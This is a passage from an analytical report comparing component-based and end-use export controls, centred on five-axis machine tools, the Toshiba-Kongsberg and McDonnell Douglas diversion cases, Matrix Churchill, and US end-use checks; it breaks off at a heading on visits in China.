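# Controlling components or controlling uses: machine tools, encryption, gene synthesis, chipmaking equipment and AI models

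## What does it mean to control a component instead of a use?

Dual-use goods have both civilian and military applications. Governments restrict trade in them mainly through export controls, which are rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, where they may go and who may have them there. This is difficult because the same kind of machine can serve both purposes. A five-axis milling machine, for example, is a computer-controlled cutting tool that moves along three straight axes and around two rotary ones at once, so it can carve a complicated curved surface without an operator stopping to reposition the metal. *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009) found export licence applications that gave moulds for shoe soles as the purpose. Submarine builders need the same kind of machine to make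 quiet propellers.

Suppose a government wants to let the shoe factory have the machine but keep it from a hostile navy. It could require a licence for every export of a milling machine with five or more axes that move together. Or it could require a licence for any machine, however crude, that the seller knows will cut propellers for that navy.

Under the rule about axes, an official can tell from the manufacturer's data sheet whether a machine needs a licence. The buyer's plans don't matter at that stage, so the shoe factory has to wait for a licence, while a navy that can make do with four axes doesn't need one. Under the rule about propellers, the shoe factory can buy freely, but whether the rule works depends on what the seller knows about a buyer who may lie, or who may change plans after the machine is installed.

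The rule about axes is a component control. It applies because of what an item is, usually because some measured value passes a threshold, regardless of what the buyer intends. The rule about propellers is an end-use control, which applies because of what somebody will do with the item. An end-user control applies because of who receives the item, for instance a company on a government blacklist. A catch-all control is an end-use or end-user rule that also covers items on no control list, even ordinary pumps and laptops.

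Practitioners usually say "list-based control" for what this report calls a component control. Wolf, Kilcrease and Helder (2022), in *Areas and Priorities for US and EU Export Control Cooperation*, describe list-based, end-user and end-use controls as the three parts of any export control system. A countrywide control is a component control that covers every buyer in a country rather than only named factories or firms. Diversion means moving an item to a use or user other than the one the buyer declared.

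### How an entry on a control list works

Much of the vocabulary is American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a long list of dual-use items. Their legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which replaced a 1979 statute that had last expired in 2001. After it expired, presidents kept the system going under emergency powers (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*).

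Each entry on the list has a code, its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Milling machines come under 2B001. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the paragraph on five-axis machines covers those with at least five axes that a controller can coordinate simultaneously. The machine must also meet a threshold for "unidirectional positioning repeatability", a measure of how far an axis strays when it returns to the same point from the same direction. The threshold is 0.9 micrometres or less for an axis shorter than one metre (a human hair is roughly 70 micrometres thick), 1.4 or less for an axis of one to four metres, and 6.0 or less for anything longer.

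The reasons for control come next, and for this machine they are national security, nuclear non-proliferation and anti-terrorism. Each reason corresponds to a column in a chart of countries. The exporter finds the row for the destination, and a mark in a relevant column means that the shipment needs a licence. In 2009 an American maker could send a five-axis machine to Germany or Japan without a licence. When a licence is needed, the exporter applies to the government, which can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. A licence exception lets an exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying. The entry for certain gear-finishing machines has an exception for shipments worth up to $5,000, but the entry for five-axis machines does not.

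The threshold also depends on the reason for control. A separate entry, 2B201, covers five-axis milling machines for nuclear non-proliferation reasons. It sets no general precision requirement, although it excludes large machines of low accuracy, so a machine too imprecise for 2B001 can still need a licence. Officials use the number of axes and the precision as proxies for what worries them, and have chosen different proxies for different concerns.

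If a control list covered only complete machines, buyers could evade it by ordering a machine in pieces. Many entries therefore also cover parts "specially designed" for the listed item, such as parts for certain flow-forming machines, which shape metal into missile motor cases. Read literally, that would include every screw. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) describe the remedy, a "catch and release" definition that took effect in October 2013. The catch broadly covers parts for use in a listed item, and the release then excludes screws, bolts and other fasteners, whatever they were developed for, made of or used to hold together.

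Another release covers parts that have moved into everyday production. A component is not "specially designed" if it has the same function, performance and fit as one in an uncontrolled product now being manufactured, such as a pick-up truck, even if an engineer first designed it for something sensitive. Changes made only for fit do not matter. In the bureau's example, a maker may reshape a fuel pump from a lightly controlled aircraft to fit inside a military aircraft, but changing the pump's performance would end the release. The definition replaces much of the question of what the designer intended with facts that someone can check decades later. Its drafters avoided the word "insignificant" because it was too subjective.

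### Allies, foreign suppliers and the reach of US rules

A threshold keeps a machine from a buyer only if nobody else will sell one. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to align their limits on exports to the Soviet bloc. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes how it worked. The members kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods, agreed on which countries to restrict, and jointly reviewed applications to export the most sensitive industrial goods. Decisions required consensus, so a single member could block a sale.

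COCOM dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, took effect in September 1996 with 33 members, according to a U.S. House of Representatives report. In this looser body, the members agree on a control list, but each decides its own licences. Wolf and colleagues point out that Wassenaar has no "no-undercut" policy, so one member may sell what another has refused.

The remaining problem is foreign availability, which is the buyer's ability to get a comparable item, in sufficient quantity, from suppliers outside the control. The US regulations in the eCFR divide this into four tests, one of which is sufficient quantity. Under the other three, an item is available in fact if the buyer's country makes it or can obtain it from a third country. It has a non-US source if the supplier is outside US jurisdiction. It is of comparable quality if it has the characteristics specified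 in the control list and is similar to the controlled item in respects such as function, performance and service life.

The remaining test is sufficient quantity. For an adversary country, this means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would not add significantly to its military potential. The size of the civilian market does not matter. A navy may need only a few machines to make its propellers, so a small foreign supplier could defeat the purpose of a control that still shuts American firms out of a much larger civilian trade.

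A finding of foreign availability can lead the Commerce Department to drop the licence requirement or to approve a licence it had refused. BIS analysts applied the four tests to five-axis machines in 2009. The president can keep the control anyway on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to end the foreign supply. These procedures apply only to national security controls and still rest on the 1979 statute, which Congress has since repealed. As amended in 1988, that statute barred unilateral national security controls on items with foreign availability. The 2018 act is milder, describing unilateral controls on widely available items as generally less effective and calling for limits on their use.

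Foreign supply weakens an end-use control too, since the navy can order elsewhere. The domestic seller then loses the navy's order, but under a component control it may lose the shoe factory's order as well.

The United States can also reduce foreign supply by claiming jurisdiction over it. Under the foreign direct product rule, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, an item made in a foreign factory falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if essential equipment in the factory is itself such a product. The rule has several versions, each limited to particular items and to particular destinations or end users. An item it covers may need a US licence even if it has never been in the United States.

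### Where catch-all controls came from

A control list doesn't cover goods below its thresholds, however well governments coordinate it. *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000) recounts, from inside the Commerce Department, how American officials realised during the 1970s that weapons programmes could use common goods that needed no licence. In the early 1980s they introduced catch-all controls for nuclear end uses. The lists shrank after the Cold War ended, and the number of individual licences the department processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999.

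In the years before and during the 1991 Gulf War, the US government discovered that Iraq had used low-level dual-use items to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Tighter thresholds to cover these goods would have been a poor solution, because they were ordinary goods with many legitimate buyers. The United States instead widened its catch-all controls through the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. According to Nilsson, more than 95 per cent of US exports in 2000 were subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the control list. Regulators can judge exports of such goods only by the buyer and the purpose.

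Catch-all controls rely on exporters to detect suspect sales. An exporter must apply for a licence if it knows, or has reason to believe, that an item will go to a weapons programme. The government published warning signs, such as a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer. Exporters objected that they could not tell which customers worried officials, so the government began telling them. It could write to a company about a particular transaction or publish the name of a suspect organisation. When BIS notifies one company that a named export now needs a licence, the notice is called an is-informed letter.

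This suggests that end-use controls may still need lists. The exporters had complained that they lacked information, and the remedy was a list of buyers. The end-use rule thus became partly an end-user rule, which a buyer can evade by using another name.

All four main multilateral regimes now have catch-all provisions, according to Wolf and colleagues. The provisions in three of the regimes cover nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's provision covers military end uses in countries under an arms embargo, and each member defines "military end use" for itself.

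### Mixed rules, and what it means for one to hold up

Few regimes use only one kind of rule. The entry for five-axis machines is clearly a component control, but it defines the item partly by its use, because it excludes special-purpose machines that can make only crankshafts, faceted jewellery parts or dental prostheses. COCOM also varied its technical limits by destination. After 1985 its members applied less restrictive limits to China than to other proscribed countries.

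The mixture of component and use controls is clearest once an application arrives. Nilsson lists what officials from several departments then consider, including whether the item suits the stated end use, the end user's record and the risk of diversion. The component determines who has to apply, but the decision depends heavily on the intended use. Choosing between the two kinds of rule therefore mostly means choosing which fact brings a transaction to the government's attention and who has to establish that fact.

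A control can "hold up" in three senses. Staying in force is the easiest to check but the least informative, because a government may keep a useless rule out of habit or drop a successful one when the threat has gone.

It is harder to tell whether the control slowed its target, because nobody can observe what the target would have built without it. Analysts have to infer the effect from the substitutes the target bought, the smuggling it attempted and the time it took to build its own machines. The National Academies give the main purpose of the Cold War controls as preventing or delaying improvements in Soviet-bloc and Chinese military capabilities. By that standard, a rule that delays an adversary by five years has achieved something even if the adversary eventually gains the capability.

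Controls also burden legitimate users, who wait for licences, lose sales or never receive a product. Under the 2018 act, the government may use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the economy. How much burden is acceptable is partly a political question, and a whole software industry might not accept what a few toolmakers tolerate.

These tests can give different results for the same rule. A control may stay in force for decades while its target buys from a third country, in which case it remains a burden but no longer keeps the component from the target. The tests also don't show where a government should place a control. Researchers have proposed separate criteria for that.

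Machine tools are one of four cases in which governments or suppliers have had to make this choice. The other three are encryption software, which scrambles data with a secret key; gene synthesis, in which companies make DNA to order; and chipmaking equipment, which includes the machines that print circuits on silicon.

| Regime | What is measured | Who is checked |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | Number of axes that move together; positioning precision | The buyer in the licence application |
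| Encryption | Length of the key, in bits | The foreign customer, if the key is above the threshold |
| Gene synthesis | Similarity of the ordered DNA to sequences from dangerous organisms | The customer placing the order |
| Chipmaking equipment | Performance of the machine; how advanced the factory's chips are | The factory receiving the machine or, under a countrywide control, every buyer in the country |

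## Did controlling machine tools by axes and accuracy work?

A propeller blade twists from hub to tip, and neighbouring blades overlap. A cutter that moves only along three straight axes always approaches the metal from the same direction, so it leaves ridges on a twisted surface and cannot reach some of it. A five-axis machine adds two rotary axes that tilt the tool or the workpiece during the cut, while a computer coordinates all five movements. On a simpler machine, the operator has to keep stopping to reposition the part, which adds error each time.

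On a submarine, those errors make noise. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes two kinds. Cavitation comes from pressure changes that the propeller blades cause in seawater, and "blade tonals" come from the blades cutting through the wake of fittings on the hull. An acoustics expert quoted in the paper said that one watt of propeller noise in the Strait of Gibraltar could be heard off Virginia. Turbine and compressor blades have similarly complex curves. Missile guidance depends on small gyroscope parts, which manufacturers often finish on grinding machines because precision matters more than size.

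Regulators needed something measurable that correlated with these uses. The number of axes indicates which shapes a machine can cut in one pass, and positioning accuracy (how close an axis comes to where the controller sent it) indicates how closely the part will match the drawing. Neither shows what a factory is making, but axes are easy to count and there are international standards for accuracy. For decades the American list controlled three- and four-axis mills by their accuracy, and five-axis mills by the number of axes alone.

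### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In the mid-1970s Soviet officials asked Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, for advanced milling machines. It refused, and then saw a French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently fill the order. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* summarises this account, which comes from an inquiry that Toshiba commissioned from an American law firm. When the Soviet officials returned in 1979 and 1980, the president of Toshiba Machine told his export manager to do whatever it took to win the order.

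The Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport bought four propeller mills for $17.4 million under contracts signed in 1981. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each mill was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes, coordinated nine axes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computer controllers and the propeller software. A second sale followed in 1983, of four five-axis propeller mills for $10.7 million.

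The rules of COCOM, the Western export-control committee, barred companies from selling the Soviet Union machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a two-axis model, the TDP 70/110, to a civilian electricity facility in Leningrad. The machine's real model number was MBP-110. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controller was for less sophisticated machinery. When Soviet officials visited the Japanese plant, engineers demonstrated only simple functions during working hours and showed the machine's full capability once the building was empty.

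According to the Tokyo District Court's judgment in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), the company attached a two-axis controller so that the machine could pass as an unrestricted lathe, obtained a certificate from MITI that the rules did not apply, and planned to convert the machine in the Soviet Union. The court found that MITI's officials normally assumed that applications were true.

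This casts doubt on the idea that a component control rests on facts anyone can check. How many axes a machine can coordinate depends partly on its controller, which somebody can change after delivery, and MITI was relying on the paperwork anyway. Horkos, a Hiroshima toolmaker, is believed to have used the same trick later, exporting about 650 machine tools without a licence between 2000 and 2008 by labelling them as lower-specification models, according to King's College London's *Export control violation by Japanese machine tool manufacturer*.

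The Toshiba sale became known through a participant, Kazuo Kumagai, who ran the Moscow office of Wako Koeki, the small trading company that had brought the parties together. Japanese officials said that in December 1985 he threatened to reveal the sale unless someone paid him, and then wrote to COCOM when nobody did. Pentagon officials said they had discovered the sale from several clues. MITI's first inquiry failed because the executives kept to an agreed story while employees burned documents in the factory furnaces. The allegations reached the press in spring 1987, and on 30 April police raided 14 Toshiba Machine offices and homes, according to a chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987).

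The criminal penalties were small. The time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed, so the convictions covered only spare cutter heads and software sent in 1984. The court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, although the first four machines alone had cost about 4.1 billion yen. Two managers received suspended sentences of ten months and a year. MITI's one-year ban on the company's trade with the Soviet bloc cost it far more, over $100 million by King's College London's estimate. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned in July 1987, two months before the inquiry cleared the parent company. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary. Both governments strengthened their export laws, and Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five.

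The US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban all Toshiba imports for up to five years. American companies that depended on Toshiba's chips and copiers lobbied hard against the ban. By the following spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intense Lobbying Cools U.S. Anger at Toshiba*, negotiators had reduced it to a three-year ban on US sales by Toshiba Machine and on federal contracts for its parent, at a cost of about $200 million a year instead of $2.5 billion.

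### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

A Pentagon source told The Christian Science Monitor that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development (*Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*). On this estimate, the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare to make up the loss.

The dates make it hard to accept that the machines made Soviet submarines quieter. Hideo Aoki, a Japanese defence critic, pointed out that the submarines had been getting quieter since about 1980, before any of the machines arrived. The naval analyst Norman Polmar thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had quietened the newest classes, the Sierra and the Akula, because the first Akula had been launched by mid-1984. Kumagai, who had interpreted for the installation team, said the machines were not fully tested until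 that autumn. King's College London dates the first two installations to December 1983, but even an installation that early left only a few months to make a propeller for a submarine launched the next summer.

The machines' location is uncertain too. Two of the nine-axis machines went to Leningrad's Baltic Shipyard, which according to the Monitor built only surface ships. Kumagai believed that the other two were at a nearby submarine yard, where Soviet technicians repeated each night what they had watched the Japanese do by day. Wrubel reports that American officials later thought the nine-axis machines had made propellers for aircraft carriers and the five-axis machines those for submarines. That weakens the Pentagon's case further, since the five-axis machines came after the nine-axis ones.

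US government sources replied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, that French machines were already in the Soviet Union but the submarines became silent only after the Toshiba sale. That contradicts Aoki's chronology. Even if it were right, it would be weak evidence that the sale made the submarines quieter, because Soviet engineers were also putting machinery on sound-absorbing mountings and reducing the noise of reactor pumps. The director of US naval intelligence said the Akula was as quiet as American analysts had not expected Soviet submarines to be until the early 1990s. His statement shows that the analysts were surprised, but it doesn't explain why the submarine was quiet.

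The Tokyo court found no proof that the sale had harmed international peace and security. Polmar's view is probably the most plausible. He thought the machines did little for the submarines then at sea but would let Soviet yards make good propellers faster and more cheaply in the long run. If he was right, the controls had been keeping something useful from the Soviet navy, though much less useful than the Pentagon's figures imply.

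### What the Commerce Department found in 2009

Twenty years later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) examined whether the rule on five-axis machines still served a purpose. At the time the rule covered any mill or grinder with five coordinated axes, however inaccurate. Watts and colleagues surveyed makers, distributors and users and reviewed seven years of licensing records.

Between 2001 and 2007 the bureau handled 217 licence applications for these machines. It approved 184, returned 30 without a decision (mostly because applicants had not supplied information it asked for) and denied 3 because of sanctions or the risk of diversion. The denial rate may understate the control's effect, because some suspect buyers may never have applied and some exporters said the process put them off trying. But most of the burden clearly fell on sales the government had no objection to.

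American export licences took 70 days on average to approve. Licences for exports to China took about three and a half months, and a third of them took five months or more. European and Japanese exporters waited almost as long for theirs, about three months, but Swiss firms waited only two to four weeks. Foreign officials also gave exporters informal hints about the likely answer, while American sellers could tell customers only that an application was pending. Some European companies advertised at trade shows that buying from them avoided the American licensing process.

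US producers estimated that export controls cost them $95.8 million in sales between 2005 and 2008, with one company accounting for $65 million of that. Most of the lost customers were in China and Russia, and they often bought instead from German or French makers, which worked under the same multilateral control list. In these cases, the US controls moved the sale to an ally but did not prevent the buyer from getting a machine.

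The bureau also found that China and Taiwan were making their own five-axis machines, with 20 Chinese companies offering 112 models and 22 Taiwanese companies offering 64. Jinan No. 2, a Chinese toolmaker, had already sold large five-axis machines to the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology and two other space institutes. Chinese military and aerospace manufacturers were reportedly using only domestic machine tools for security reasons.

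Chinese toolmakers had gained some of their expertise by buying foreign companies and forming joint ventures, which a control on shipping machines does not cover. In 2005 Dalian Machine Tool Group bought 70 per cent of Zimmermann, a German maker of large five-axis mills. Beijing No. 1 Machine Tool had a joint venture with Okuma of Japan. The German Siemens 840D was the most widely used controller in both Western and Chinese machines, and BIS knew of no restriction on re-exporting a Chinese machine that contained it.

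BIS concluded that certain mills were available in China and Taiwan in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. It made no such finding for grinders because it lacked the data.

The weakest part of the assessment is its evidence on quality. Since the list specified only the number of axes, a crude five-axis mill was formally comparable to an excellent one. BIS also looked at positioning accuracy, but most Chinese and Taiwanese makers did not publish it, and those that did used different standards. Its comparison includes only 23 of the 112 Chinese models. Among machines with less than two metres of travel, the Chinese ones measured by the main international standard were accurate to between 8 and 12 micrometres, and the best American ones to 3 micrometres. The evidence therefore supported releasing mediocre machines, but not the best ones.

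In line with this distinction, BIS recommended easier exports for machines no better than those already available abroad, and an accuracy limit in the multilateral lists. In the longer run it wanted a limit based on volumetric accuracy, the error at the tool's tip anywhere in the working space, which would be a better guide to the finished part's accuracy than the error along one axis. Both the toolmakers surveyed and the US standards institute favoured this measure, but no standard for measuring it was in wide use.

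### From counting axes to measuring repeatability

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor, agreed on accuracy limits in December 2012, and the United States adopted them the following June. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013) lists limits that vary with axis length, because long axes are harder to make accurate. A smaller number means a more accurate machine, so lowering a limit releases machines from control.

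| Version of 2B001 | What it measures | Five-axis mills covered |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2013 | Number of axes | All |
| 2013 | Positioning accuracy, in micrometres | 3.0 or less (axis under 1 m); 4.5 or less (1 to 2 m); 4.5 + 7 × (length in metres − 2) or less (2 m and over) |
| 2015 | Unidirectional positioning repeatability, in micrometres | 1.1 or less (under 1 m); 1.4 or less (1 to 4 m); 6.0 or less (4 m and over) |
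| Current | The same | 0.9 or less; 1.4 or less; 6.0 or less, for the same lengths |

In 2009, BIS showed that shorter machines accurate to 8 micrometres or worse were available in China and Taiwan. The 2013 limits went further and released many considerably more accurate machines from control. Chinese makers may well have improved in those four years.

Controls based on positioning accuracy had a loophole because the same machine could score badly before its controller was programmed to compensate for error and well afterward. Part of an axis's error is systematic, so the controller can correct it. A drive screw with a slightly wrong pitch, for example, overshoots by the same amount every time. Repeatability measures only the scatter between repeated moves, which compensation cannot remove. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation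 and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) gives this as a reason for changing the measure.

The change also affected which machines were controlled. According to the bureau, a machine's positioning accuracy is generally one to three times its repeatability. The 2013 entry covered a mill with a three-metre axis accurate to 11 micrometres, because the limit at that length was 11.5. By the bureau's ratio, the same mill's repeatability would be between 3.7 and 11 micrometres, well outside the 2015 limit of 1.4.

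Such a mill may still need a licence, because the separate nuclear entry, 2B201, has no general precision requirement for five-axis machines. The revisions therefore cut US national security controls more than they cut paperwork. The current entry in the eCFR still relies on measurements of one axis at a time, rather than the volumetric limit that BIS wanted in 2009.

### Russia since 2022

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia's arms factories needed more machine tools and spare parts, and Western governments wanted to stop the supply altogether. Precision thresholds are better suited to keeping the best machines from a country while ordinary trade continues. A factory making drone engines or shell casings can use many machines that are much less precise than the 0.9-micrometre threshold.

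The allies therefore added restrictions based on customs codes, the numbers that exporters put on shipping declarations. In May 2023 the United States extended its Russia controls to every item in three chapters of the tariff schedule, one of which contains machine tools. The European Union also restricts exports to Russia by customs code. A code identifies the type of machine, such as a computer-controlled lathe, regardless of its accuracy. A customs officer can apply it without an engineer's help, and investigators can follow it through trade statistics. A restriction based on these codes is still a component control, but it has almost no threshold and applies to a whole country. It also covers Russian factories that do no military work, which the allies were now willing to accept.

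Russia kept getting the machines by other routes. StateWatch's *Lost Machines* describes Russian companies buying lathes made by Tsugami, a Japanese firm, through its Chinese division, because direct export from Japan is illegal. In 2009 BIS pointed to more than a dozen foreign toolmakers with factories in China or other countries to which exports needed a licence. It was concerned then that local firms would learn from them. For Russia, a foreign-owned plant in China is more immediately useful as a place to buy the machines.

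Taiwan, which had banned such sales in January 2023, was another reported source. According to a Washington Post investigation described by Taiwan News, the Moscow importer I Machine Technology obtained Taiwanese precision tools that year while supporting Russia's attack-drone programme. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the importer and its Taiwanese partner said the shipments were spare parts outside the controls. Taiwan raised its fine for a first offence more than fifteenfold, to about $32,000, which is still small compared with the value of the trade. American licences for five-axis machines in 2004-2007 were worth an average of about $420,000 each.

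China's own machine-tool industry matters more than either route. In April 2024 US officials said that nearly 70 per cent of Russia's machine-tool imports in the last quarter of 2023 had come from China. Changing how Western governments define a machine tool does not affect Chinese companies that sell their own.

### Duration, burden and delay

The control has held up in the simplest sense, in that some form of it has been in force since COCOM's time, through the end of the Cold War and several changes to the measure it uses. But the national security entry now covers far fewer five-axis machines than it did in 2009.

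The rule was a heavy burden on the companies concerned but a small one on the economy. American firms exported only 515 five-axis machines between 2005 and 2007, 12 of them to China, and few US producers were left to complain. This probably helps explain why the rule stayed unchanged until 2013, even though its own administrators had called it ineffective in 2009.

The evidence on whether the control delayed buyers is mixed. The Soviet Union needed years and a good deal of deception to get its propeller mills, which suggests that the control made them hard to buy, but it had apparently bought French ones in the meantime. China had a domestic industry by 2009. The published accuracy of its machines still lagged behind that of the best American ones, but nobody can say how much of that gap was due to the control rather than the difficulty of building such machines.

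A control might still have had the most effect on Russia. BIS found only one Russian maker of five-axis machines in 2009, and the country's arms industry was still importing machine tools in large numbers after 2022. Russia depended on foreign suppliers, which an export control needs in order to work, but by then the largest of them was outside the control.

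## Can a promise about end use be checked after delivery?

Toshiba Machine lied to the Japanese authorities about both its machine and its customer. An engineer could, in principle, have exposed the first lie by examining the machine in the factory. The second lie was about what would happen in Leningrad after delivery, which nobody could inspect from Tokyo. A government that licenses a machine tool for a civilian factory usually relies on a promise about what will happen after delivery, which it can test in several ways.

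### From the buyer's statement to the sanction

The buyer first states in writing where it will use the item and for what. A dishonest buyer loses nothing by signing, so officials learn little about the buyer's intentions from the statement. But they can later compare its definite claim with the facts, and they have grounds for complaint if the two differ.

The government may then attach conditions to the licence. In 1994 the US Commerce Department imposed 14 conditions on the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas's sale of machine tools to China. GAO's *Export Controls* (1996), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, lists them all. The machines could run only programs for approved civil aircraft parts, with password protection where applicable. Each machine needed a meter to record its operating hours. The buyer could not resell or transfer the machines without US approval, and McDonnell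 Douglas had to report on their use every quarter for two years after installation.

Conditions like these give an inspector something specific to look for, but some officials doubted their value even then. A meter records how long a machine has run but not what it has made. Company staff might notice a part that did not belong to the approved aircraft, but they could not tell whether it was for a weapon or another commercial product.

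Officials can also visit the buyer before deciding on a licence. This pre-licence check can show that the company exists and does the kind of work it claims, but not what it will do three years later.

A post-shipment verification is a visit after delivery. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers Russia and Belarus, describes the American procedure. A bureau analyst selects a shipment and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer then visits the site, collects evidence and recommends a rating. "Favourable" means the use complies with the licence and the regulations, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a breach. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused access or had no office at its address.

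The officer can see whether the machine is there and what it is cutting that day. It is much harder to find out what it was used for last month, especially in chip factories, where production lines share equipment.

The US government has limited power over a foreign buyer that has broken its promise. It can fine an American exporter, but its usual sanction against the buyer is to make future purchases harder. BIS puts the buyer on an internal watch list, so that later licence applications get more scrutiny, and may also name it publicly. These measures matter only to a buyer that wants more American goods. Investigations are also slow, generally taking four to five years.

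### McDonnell Douglas in China

The machines McDonnell Douglas sold came from a plant in Columbus, Ohio, that had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. The buyer was CATIC, a Chinese state company that did most of the purchasing for China's military and also bought for many civil aviation organisations. Nineteen of the machines needed individual licences, and ten of those had five axes. CATIC promised to install them in a new machining centre and use them to make parts for 40 airliners it was building with McDonnell Douglas.

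Commerce did not make a pre-licence check because the machining centre did not exist yet. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported that the machines had more capacity than 40 airliners required, and in July 1994 the press reported that China would build only 20. Commerce considered the risk of diversion low, partly because McDonnell Douglas staff were to work at the centre for at least four years. On 13 September, the day before Commerce issued the licences, the US embassy reported that it had CATIC's written assurance but that CATIC had not decided where to put the centre.

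McDonnell Douglas shipped most of the machines between November 1994 and February 1995. When its staff took an inventory on 24 March, they found six of them at the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made fighter aircraft, cruise missiles and motorcycles and had no part in the airliner project. Nanchang later put one of the six, a press for shaping sheet metal, in a new building designed for it, which makes a storage mix-up unlikely. US prosecutors alleged that CATIC had sold some of the equipment to Nanchang before McDonnell Douglas applied for the licences.

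The exporter noticed the diversion about five weeks after the last shipment and reported it in writing on 4 April. The government acted more slowly. Commerce took six weeks to suspend the licences for machines still outside China, and more than six months to open an investigation, which it did only after the Defense Department asked. US officials did not visit Nanchang themselves, because the Chinese government objected to post-shipment checks. The last parts of the press reached an approved factory in Shanghai in August 1996, about 17 months after the inventory.

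US officials told GAO that the conditions had worked. This was a reasonable view, since the inspection caught the diversion early and CATIC moved the machines before anyone misused them. But the inspectors' task was easy because five of the six machines were still in their crates and the press had no electricity. If all six had been running, the inspectors would have had to find out what the machines were making, and the conditions were much less useful for that.

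McDonnell Douglas also had a commercial interest in staying on good terms with the company it was monitoring. It valued the machine tools at about $5 million, while the airliner programme was reportedly worth about $1 billion. CATIC had written that the sale would strongly influence their cooperation. McDonnell Douglas did report the diversion. Four months later it asked Commerce to let the machines stay at Nanchang, but Commerce refused.

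### Matrix Churchill and Iraq

An Iraqi-controlled company bought Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in the English Midlands, in 1987. Two of its contracts were for machines to make shell fuses and rocket-launcher parts in Iraq. The British government granted export licences on the basis of a stated civil use, according to *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996), in which HM Customs & Excise, the prosecuting department, gives its side of the case.

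West German authorities warned Britain in March and May 1990 that Iraq was using the machines for military purposes, and Customs officers visited the company in June. British intelligence already had relevant information from Paul Henderson, a company director and informant who had handed over blueprints in October 1989 and described the Iraqi rocket project in March 1990, but nobody connected it with the German warnings. According to Customs, Henderson never mentioned that his company was supplying the project. Customs investigators had also seen an intelligence report on the exports in 1989 but missed its significance, and the report was discarded in a routine clear-out in May 1990.

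Customs charged Henderson and two colleagues in February 1991. The trial collapsed in November 1992, after the former trade minister Alan Clark gave evidence about a meeting with toolmakers in January 1988. He accepted that the toolmakers might have concluded from the meeting that they did not need to state the machines' true use.

Sir Richard Scott, a judge, then led a public inquiry. MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam* summarises his finding that some time after August 1988, junior ministers had agreed to interpret the export guidelines for Iraq more liberally, without telling Parliament or Customs. Scott also concluded that William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, would not have let the applications through if he had known what the intelligence agencies knew.

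A better inspection system would have solved only part of this problem. The government already had some of the evidence, and applicants had reason to think that ministers did not want a truthful answer. It was also hard to establish afterwards where the exports had gone. In 1996 an MP asked which equipment sent to Iraq under temporary licences had ended up in weapons production. Ian Lang, the minister responsible for trade, replied that he could not say with certainty (Hansard, 1996).

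### How many checks the United States makes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before a licensing decision. Officers stationed abroad did about 88 per cent of the checks, or roughly 1,600. The comparable figure for the previous year was just over 1,400, according to a draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026).

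The same draft lists 11 officers abroad in 2025, often covering several countries each. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* describes a budget request to raise the number from 25 to more than 65. The 11 and the 25 may differ because of recent hiring, or because the 25 includes vacant posts.

The audit on Russia and Belarus gives the clearest breakdown of results. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS made 676 checks connected with the two countries.

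| Rating | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavourable | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | 94 | 14% |

These percentages don't measure how often buyers break their promises, because analysts choose shipments that look risky and an unverified result may mean only that an officer could not get in. The State Department's separate checks on arms exports produce more bad results; a little under a third of the cases closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

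BIS often failed to act on what its officers found. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General reports that BIS never put 15 of the 94 unverified companies on the watch list, and added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. In one case, adding a company took 706 days. BIS replied, correctly, that the checks had nevertheless identified violations and companies whose legitimacy it could not establish.

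### Visits in China

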